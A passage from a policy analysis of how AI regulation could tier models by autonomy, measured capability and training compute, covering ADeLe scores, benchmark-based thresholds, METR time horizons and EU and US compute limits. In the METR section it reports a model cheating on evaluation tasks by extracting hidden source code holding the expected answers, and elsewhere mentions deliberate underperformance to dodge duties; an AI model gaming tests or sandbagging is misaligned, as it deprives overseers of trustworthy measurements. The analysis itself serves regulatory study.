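
Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also focus on a system's traits but measure them by degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Goal complexity covers how well an agent can break a difficult goal into smaller ones and balance them. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment and how much that environment matters to people. An agent with limited influence scores 1 for efficacy if it acts in a simulation, 2 if it acts on the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical things directly.

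This table gives their ratings for four systems and adds the tier that each would probably have under the institute's count.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Probable tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | RT1 or RT2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | RT1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | RT1 or RT2 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | RT1 or RT2 |

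The count barely distinguishes a program that plays Go from a car that can run somebody over. The profiles distinguish them more clearly, mainly because they include efficacy, which the institute leaves out. If officials added efficacy to the count as a fourth trait, MuZero would score weakly on it but keep its two strong marks. Efficacy would lower MuZero's tier only if it limited how much the other traits contribute.

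The profiles also depend heavily on judgement. An agent with complete control over a simulated environment scores 3 for efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but they give AlphaGo, which dominates Go, a 1 because the rules of the game constrain it. They say that efficacy rises dramatically when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users, but their scale doesn't measure the number of users. They don't say how to turn four scores into one set of duties, so a regulator would still have to choose weights or cut-offs.

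They do link some individual scores to oversight. An agent that scores 1 for autonomy may need only periodic review, while one that scores 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Tools, memory and new users can change an agent's profile, so they suggest reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. A model that thousands of companies build into their own products could therefore need thousands of profiles.

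### Autonomy as a design choice

The institute's test treats autonomy as a capability of the system. By contrast, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The paper defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, at level 2 a collaborator who shares it, and at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for advice. At level 4 the user only approves important actions or removes obstacles. At level 5 the user can only watch and press an emergency off switch.

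The levels are already used outside academic work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies classify the agents they build for their own use, adopts them and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. But a law that referred to a level by number would have to name the scale, because scales differ. At level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent leads and consults the user, while at level 3 on the scale by Morris and colleagues, who also proposed the grid of AGI levels, the person and the AI are equal partners.

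Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent and evidence of how it behaves, and would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or setting. To check the level, testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it didn't succeed often enough, they would give it more and more help until it did, and the amount of help it needed would determine its level.

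This procedure partly undermines the distinction between autonomy and capability. An agent that fails when working alone because it is incompetent gets a low level, even if its developer designed it to run unattended. The levels also don't measure risk directly. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do something risky as soon as a user clicks "approve" may be about as dangerous as one that doesn't ask.

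Certificates could still help with a system like Astra. A regulator could put a version that has to consult its user in RT2 and a version that runs unattended in RT3, giving the company a reason to keep people involved. That would work as long as the company ran the model on its own computers and controlled which version people used. If it released the model for anyone to download, users could remove the requirement to consult them. Aguirre's test, which measures how easily people can make a system autonomous, would then be a better guide to the model's tier.

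## Measuring generality and capability level

A tier based on generality or intelligence works only if someone can tell how general or intelligent a system is, and the proposals for such tiers leave much of that to judgement. Similarly, the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to models with "significant generality", but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the Act never defines the phrase. It is therefore unclear whether a model that performs many different tasks within biology qualifies.

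In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published two studies by outside experts that propose ways to measure AI models. The first scores how general a model is, to decide whether it counts as general-purpose. The second scores how capable it is, to decide whether it belongs with the most advanced models, which carry extra duties under the Act. Neither study sets Commission policy. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so the results are useful mainly as illustrations. A legislator who wanted a tier for strong AI or superintelligence could try the same methods with higher cut-offs.

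### Scoring a model by the difficulty it can handle

A test score depends on how hard the questions are, so getting 40% on a hard exam can take more ability than getting 80% on an easy one. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, avoid this problem by finding the difficulty level at which a model succeeds half the time. They recommend ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a method Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

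ADeLe first has GPT-4o rate each test question by how much of each of several abilities it requires, from 0 (none) to 5+, following written descriptions of every level. A puzzle about overlapping groups might require level 4 in logical reasoning and level 0 in understanding other people's minds. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with the ones they agreed on (0.86 on average, where 1 is the maximum).

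The model under test then answers the questions. To measure one ability, the testers group the questions by how much they demand of it and leave out any that demand more of something else. If a model fails a question that mainly tests arithmetic, obscure vocabulary is then less likely to be the reason. Finally, the testers fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates, which has the general form

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k* × (*d* − *a*))).

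Here *P* is the chance of success, *d* is the difficulty of the question, *a* is the model's ability, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. When *d* equals *a*, *P* is one half. If *a* is 4 and *k* is 1.5, the model gets about 82% of level 3 questions right and 18% of level 5 questions.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding 500 copies of the hardest questions would push that percentage below 40% but leave the ability score unchanged. This is an advantage for a regulator, who could replace the questions while keeping the same cut-off.

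Burden and colleagues apply the method to attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They chose these four domains from a list of 14, and they average the domain scores. They accept that a different selection may be defensible. A law about risk might need one, because the four domains leave out planning, which an agent needs to carry out a long task without supervision.

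### How the cut-off changes who is covered

The table gives the average scores of five of the 15 models in the study, and whether each would pass at three possible cut-offs.

| Model | Average score | Passes 3.5 | Passes 4.0 | Passes 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
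| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the 15 models pass with a cut-off of 3.5, four with 4.0 and only o1 with 4.5. Burden and colleagues don't recommend a cut-off, but they think 4.0 fits what regulators would expect of competent performance, and they name GPT-4o as a model that passes it. However, their table gives GPT-4o 3.90, so it fails at 4.0, though it would pass at 3.75. Perhaps they rounded the score up, but a developer whose legal duties depended on the cut-off would need to know whether scores are rounded.

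The type of average makes much less difference, at least for these models. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, while the geometric mean and especially the harmonic mean penalise weak domains. A model that scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. But for 12 of the 15 real models, the arithmetic and harmonic means differ by less than 0.1, and the choice of mean doesn't change which models pass at thresholds of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. A rule that counted passes in separate domains would be more sensitive. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three out of four, but find that changing the required number can change the status of several models at once.

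The most surprising result in the table is that DeepSeek's small model outscores GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which has nearly 30 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). DeepSeek made the small model by distillation, which means training it on the answers of a much larger one. It probably scores so well because knowledge is not one of the four domains. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, whereas models that reason at length before answering do better at logic and abstraction. A small model that reasons well but has little knowledge could therefore pass the cut-off and still be less help to a criminal than a larger model that fails it.

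A capability cut-off can also conflict with the Act's guidance. Recital 98 suggests treating any model with at least a billion parameters as general-purpose, provided its developer trained it on a large amount of data in the usual way. Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 1.61, would qualify under that guidance, but a capability cut-off of 4.0 would exclude even Llama 3.1 405B.

### One score from four tests

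The Act's upper category covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk because they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the provision, which lets officials evaluate these capabilities with "indicators and benchmarks" or presume them from training compute, a proxy that is easier to measure. In the second study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) work out how to evaluate the capabilities with benchmarks.

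The study's example uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; GPQA-diamond, whose science questions can take an expert more than half an hour; the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems; and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A model that does well on one usually does well on the others, so its four scores overlap a lot. The study combines them into one number using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique.

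Principal component analysis is easiest to picture with two tests. Each model is a point on a graph, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming, the points form a long, thin cloud. The line along the length of the cloud is the first principal component, and a model's position along that line is its overall score. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining differences, such as when a model is better at programming than its mathematics score would suggest. The same method works with four tests, where the cloud has four dimensions.

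Hobbhahn and colleagues collected results for 33 models. They first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread, so that a test with widely scattered scores wouldn't dominate. The first component then accounted for 69% of the variation between models, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. They treat the first as a measure of general capability. With each test result written as a fraction of correct answers, the formula is

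Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

A score of zero is the average of the 33 models. Once the tests are on a common scale, each contributes roughly a quarter of the total. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it were closest together, so a difference of one percentage point counts for more.

The regulator would then choose a reference model, GPT-4o in the example, and set the cut-off at its score. This table applies the formula to GPT-4o and two invented models.

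| Test | Model A: result → points | Model B: result → points | GPT-4o: result → points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.80 → 2.08 | 0.60 → 1.56 | 0.735 → 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.70 → 2.29 | 0.40 → 1.31 | 0.439 → 1.44 |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.90 → 2.07 | 0.50 → 1.15 | 0.476 → 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.95 → 1.88 | 0.80 → 1.58 | 0.902 → 1.79 |
| Constant | −5.25 | −5.25 | −5.25 |
| Score | 3.07 | 0.35 | 0.98 |

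The published score for GPT-4o is 0.99, and the small difference comes from rounding the multipliers. Model A is well above the reference and would have high-impact capabilities, while Model B would not. A plain average of the four results (84% for A, 57.5% for B and 64% for GPT-4o) leads to the same decisions, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a similar approach if the regulator wants the simplest method.

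The choice of reference model matters far more than the statistics. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. With o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two do. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. At a cut-off of 4.0 in the first study, GPT-4o would not count as a general-purpose model, yet here it is the reference for the most advanced ones. A regulator who used both methods would have to choose the cut-offs together.

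The study suggests running the tests in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, so Model B would stop there. The next stage is GPQA-diamond and MATH, with illustrative pass marks of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass both would take the remaining tests, which in the full proposal include longer programming and machine-learning tasks for agents. Each test should cost less than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days, which is little for any company that can train such a model. But the published formula includes no agent tasks, so it measures almost nothing relevant to the argument about autonomy.

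### Uneven skills and unstable factors

Critics of capability-based rules argue that capability is too hard to measure to base a law on. Part of the problem is that a model's capability varies across tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that models can solve very hard university mathematics and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. Any single score hides this variation, and a staged test can make the problem worse. A hypothetical model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and perfect results on the other three tests would score 3.96, higher than any of the 33 real models, but the first stage would screen it out.

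The ADeLe Team, which includes ADeLe's inventors, has a deeper objection to principal component analysis and similar techniques. Researchers who applied them to AI models have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on which models and tests they included. These techniques give steadier results for humans because people's abilities change slowly, whereas developers replace all the leading models every few months.

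The technique also finds only abilities that vary between models. If every model writes grammatical English, grammar explains none of the differences between them and gets no weight. An ability that no model has yet also gets no weight. This is a serious weakness in a tool for spotting danger, because a new and worrying ability would probably appear in one or two models first and barely affect the weights.

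ADeLe avoids this instability by fixing the list of abilities in advance and scoring each model separately. But people have to choose the list, so the scores depend on their judgement. GPT-4o, which rates the questions, is also now much weaker than the models a regulator would most want to test. All four researchers who recommended ADeLe to the Joint Research Centre had helped to create it. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it makes independent trials more important.

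Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much their ranking depends on the data. When they dropped any one of the four tests, only 3% to 4% of model pairs changed order. When they dropped MMLU-Pro and HumanEval together, about 10% did. The ranking is stable enough to tell a leading model from a mediocre one, but it is less reliable near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have overtaken it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond. The smallest random error the researchers simulated was larger than that.

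Errors in running a test can be much larger than statistical errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last with −2.66 because it kept reaching its limit on answer length before it had finished. A regulator who took this result at face value would have placed R1 below models that it easily outperforms. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures.

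### Saturated and contaminated tests

The formula also has a ceiling of 4.90 (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25), which is the score of a model that answers every question correctly. When several models get nearly everything right, they all score close to 4.90, and researchers call the benchmark saturated. A model that had only mastered the university syllabus could then score about the same as one that could solve famous unsolved problems.

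Hobbhahn and colleagues would treat a benchmark as saturated, and replace it, once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum. They thought HumanEval might have reached that point by May 2025. That maximum may be below 100%, because the answer key is wrong for some questions. On ADeLe's scale, testers can add harder questions without changing older models' scores much, but someone first has to write questions that are hard enough and know the answers.

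Contamination also distorts scores. A model's training data, much of it from the internet, may include the test questions and their answers. Suppose a model could solve 60% of the questions on GPQA-diamond without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It will get that fifth right and 60% of the rest, scoring 68%. The extra eight points add 0.26 to its overall score, about the gap between GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro.

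A regulator could guard against this by keeping some questions secret, but developers need to see the test if they are supposed to check for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want public benchmarks for self-assessment and suggest hidden ones as a check. They would also let a regulator's own result override a lower one from the developer, because developers might make a model deliberately underperform to avoid the duties.

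### One model, several results

Even with sound questions, a test's result depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the same Astra model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the foundation's standard set-up, which treats every company's models alike. The higher one came from a set-up with OpenAI-designed features for managing the information the model keeps in view during a long task.

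Both scores are legitimate. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the other is better evidence of what Astra can do for a skilled user, whether a customer or a criminal. Burden and colleagues want regulators to specify the tools and other components in advance and keep them the same for every model, which here would produce the 62.7% score. That rule seems too generous for a tier meant to reflect the worst that a model could do. If the legal cut-off were 80%, the choice of set-up alone would determine Astra's tier.

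METR got an even wider spread for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. This resembles ADeLe's score, with human working time in place of rated difficulty. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended on how the testers counted such attempts (METR, 2026).

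| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the task without cheating, while counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, because real work rarely comes with a hidden answer to copy. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

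METR still concluded, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. But those benchmark results came from OpenAI, whose lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says that needing approval didn't change its conclusions, and warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator whose own measurement failed in the same way might also have to rely on what the developer chose to share.

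The results also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models hadn't changed. Measuring ability by task length can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legislator who wanted tiers at equal steps of ability couldn't set them at equal multiples of task length.

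### Tests that favour work a computer can check

Most of these benchmarks use tasks with answers that a computer can check. That also lets developers train models intensively on such tasks, so the results may overstate AI's abilities. The writer Ramez Naam makes this criticism of METR's time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. He adds that at OpenAI the horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

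METR has tried to correct the bias. In November 2026 it published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as evidence that the relevant abilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update. In one of METR's tasks, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

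A law that measures capability by checkable tasks might therefore place a model in the strong-AI tier while it still lacked the judgement to do most professional work. Whether that would be a mistake depends on the purpose of the tier. A model with poor judgement is unlikely to replace a research director, but it could still be dangerous in computer attacks, where success is easy to check and the attacker can keep trying.

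### Working with uncertain measurements

The simplest reply to the objection is that a law only requires determining which side of a line a model falls on, and a rough measurement is often enough for that. If the line were a time horizon of 4 hours, Sol would be above it under every way of counting, even at the bottom of METR's lowest range. If the line were 20 hours, METR's normal rule would give a best estimate below it but a range that extends well above it.

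The law then has to specify how officials use a range to classify a model. If a model enters the high tier only when the whole range is above the line, a developer benefits from vague testing. If it enters when any part of the range is above the line, the developer has a reason to pay for better tests, because a narrower range may get the model out. The second rule works like a rebuttable presumption and fits the argument for treating capable models as high-risk by default. But under that rule a poor enough test would put almost every model in the high tier, so the regulator would need to set a minimum standard for the tests.

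Reference models also make capability thresholds easier to interpret. "At least as capable as GPT-4o" is fairly clear, while a score of 0.99 means little by itself. A regulator can run the reference model and the model being assessed on the same questions with the same software, so some errors cancel out. For example, if a faulty answer key lowers both scores by two points, the models' order doesn't change. Contamination may not cancel out, since one developer's training data can include the questions when another's doesn't.

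To keep up with new models, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, cut-offs and testing instructions every six months. This deals with saturation, but as the cut-off rises with the best models, an older model can drop out of the tier without having become any safer. That is consistent with the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It fits less well with the general argument about risk, because a model that could help with a serious crime in January can still do so in July unless defences have improved. A regulator could keep a fixed reference model as a minimum and use the six-monthly revision only to replace saturated tests. At each replacement, the same models would need to be run on both the old and new tests for a period, so that officials could convert scores between them.

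### Above human level

Measurement becomes harder at the levels where a tier for superintelligence would begin. Burden and colleagues want to tie each difficulty level to human performance, so that one person in ten can solve a level 1 task, one in 100 a level 2 task, and one in 10^*n* a level *n* task. They haven't yet calibrated the scores in their table this way. They think a few dozen people per question would be enough for the lower levels. But they would need to test around 100,000 people to find one who could solve a level 5 task, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions or recruit experts.

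If the existing levels did match that scale, o1's 5.33 would mean that it solves half of the tasks that only one person in about 214,000 can solve. Level 10 would be one person in 10 billion, which is more people than are alive, so no human comparison is possible beyond that level, even in principle. In practice, the problem starts at a lower level, because ADeLe puts all of its hardest questions in a single level, 5+, and o1's average is already in the range where ADeLe doesn't distinguish degrees of difficulty.

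Time horizons have the same problem, mainly because it is expensive to time human experts on long tasks. A 270-hour task takes a skilled person almost seven working weeks. If METR paid one expert to do each of 100 such tasks once, it would be paying for 27,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of one person's work. Testers can estimate the times instead, but then the human baseline is partly a guess.

Some methods don't need people. The makers of chess programs, for instance, rank them by having them play one another. Benchmarks can also rank models. The research group Epoch AI has an index that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together, based on which models do well on which tests, and Anthropic has its own version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version to study the company's progress,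 including models the company hadn't released. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Such an index can show roughly how much more capable one model is than another on the index's own scale, but not whether either is superintelligent, because the calculation doesn't include human performance. The ADeLe Team adds that the scale shifts whenever new models and tests are added, so a legal cut-off would need constant adjustment. Tests for particular hazards are less affected by this problem because they measure whether a model can do one specified thing.

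To apply a superintelligence tier, though, a regulator would only have to show that a model clearly exceeds the best humans, not measure by how much. Officials could give the same tasks to the model and to leading experts, and have independent judges compare the results without knowing which is which. This would work well in mathematics or programming, where the judges can check the answers, but badly in fields such as economic strategy, where they might mistake a better answer than their own for an error. If the model did better than the experts on most tasks in checkable fields, that would be good evidence of superhuman ability there. If the judges preferred the experts' answers in other fields, the regulator couldn't tell whether those answers were better or the judges were wrong.

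## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Testers can't measure a model's capability until it is finished or nearly finished, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. Training compute can be estimated before training starts. By then the developer has to reserve the chips and choose the model's size and the amount of data, which is enough to estimate the number of operations. Most laws that single out advanced AI models therefore do so by training compute.

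### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this practice. It relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler expect risk to rise with capability, partly because more people will rely on a more capable model.

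Compute also has practical advantages. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. A developer that evades a threshold by using less compute will usually get a weaker model, at least while its methods stay the same. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros, so a threshold at that level leaves out most universities and start-ups without needing a separate exemption.

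Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and direct estimates of risk are better guides to danger than training compute. But both are much harder to produce, and nobody knows until after a model's release how many people will use it.

### Calculating a model's training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard approximation for large language models:

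*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

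6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same figure from Austria's regulator, RTR.

The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so with 37 billion as *P*, the result is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using 671 billion by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above a threshold of 10^25.

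A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about eleven weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

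Both methods leave room for error, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might really have used 1.04 × 10^25. The result also depends on what the developer includes. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the operations used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, exploratory research, and the training of any older model whose answers the new one learns from.

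### Thresholds in laws and bills

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, for models that generate language, images or video | Commission guideline from July 2025, not binding |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
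| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | In force since January 2026 |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | 10^26 | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
| Sanders–Casar bill, temporary pause | 10^25, according to press coverage | In committee |
| Future of Life Institute, prohibition | 10^27 | Proposal only |

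The Sanders–Casar figure is the least certain. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. Sanders and Casar's own summary describes the pause but gives no number. The permanent ban on superintelligence depends on the bill's definition of the term, not on compute.

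Training compute follows a model's size only loosely, as the EU's lower threshold shows. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It had first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its training used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

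The rules also differ in how easily officials can change the threshold. The Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold itself, through a delegated act. Under AGORA's copy of S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The bill would also require the Secretary to recommend ways for regulation to keep up with more efficient training.

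### Pressure to raise the EU's figure

Far more models exceed these thresholds now than when legislators chose them. By July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more, and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch also counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP that summer, but estimated that only a handful exceeded 10^26. Exact counts are impossible because many leading developers don't publish their training compute.

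*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. If the forecast is right, a class that the EU created for a few exceptional models will contain more than 100 by then.

Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note. But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*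 (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 was another opportunity to revise the threshold, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which describes the Omnibus's changes in detail, mentions none to the 10^25 figure.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a wider range of tests and found faster progress.

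The table shows the training compute needed to reach a capability that initially requires 10^25 FLOP, assuming that efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year. The last column shows where a threshold would be if officials raised it in line with the compute used in the largest training runs, which Heim and Koessler say has been growing about fourfold a year.

| Years later | Same capability, threefold | Same capability, sixfold | Threshold that follows the largest runs |
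|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk could be matched three years later by one trained with too little compute to meet even the EU's threshold for general-purpose AI.

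The real rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of between about 5.3 and 1.8 a year. Over three years, the compute needed for the capability in the table could fall to anywhere between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a roughly 25-fold range. The estimate is also based on how well models predicted text from Wikipedia and news articles, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate.

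Because of this drift, officials have to decide what the threshold is for. If it marks a fixed level of danger, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient, but if it marks the most advanced models, they should raise it as training runs grow. Even at the slower rate in the table, the two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of about 1,700 after three years. The Act allows the Commission to adjust the figure to reflect "the state of the art", which suggests raising it. The argument for regulating capable models because of the harm they could do supports lowering it, unless society's defences have improved.

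Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold. More efficient training makes a given amount of compute more dangerous, which supports lowering it. Two reasons support raising it: experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper computing brings in smaller companies, for which the duties are a heavier burden. France and Germany's argument for raising the threshold is a reasonable one about cost, but it doesn't show that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has become safer since 2024.

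### Capability that training compute misses

More training compute does not always mean more capability, even among models released at about the same time, which makes gradual drift harder to manage. Epoch concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the stronger model and came out about five months later. OpenAI has published neither figure, so Epoch inferred this from indirect evidence. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI gained more from additional training of a smaller model than it would have from building a larger one. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, so the reversal may have been temporary.

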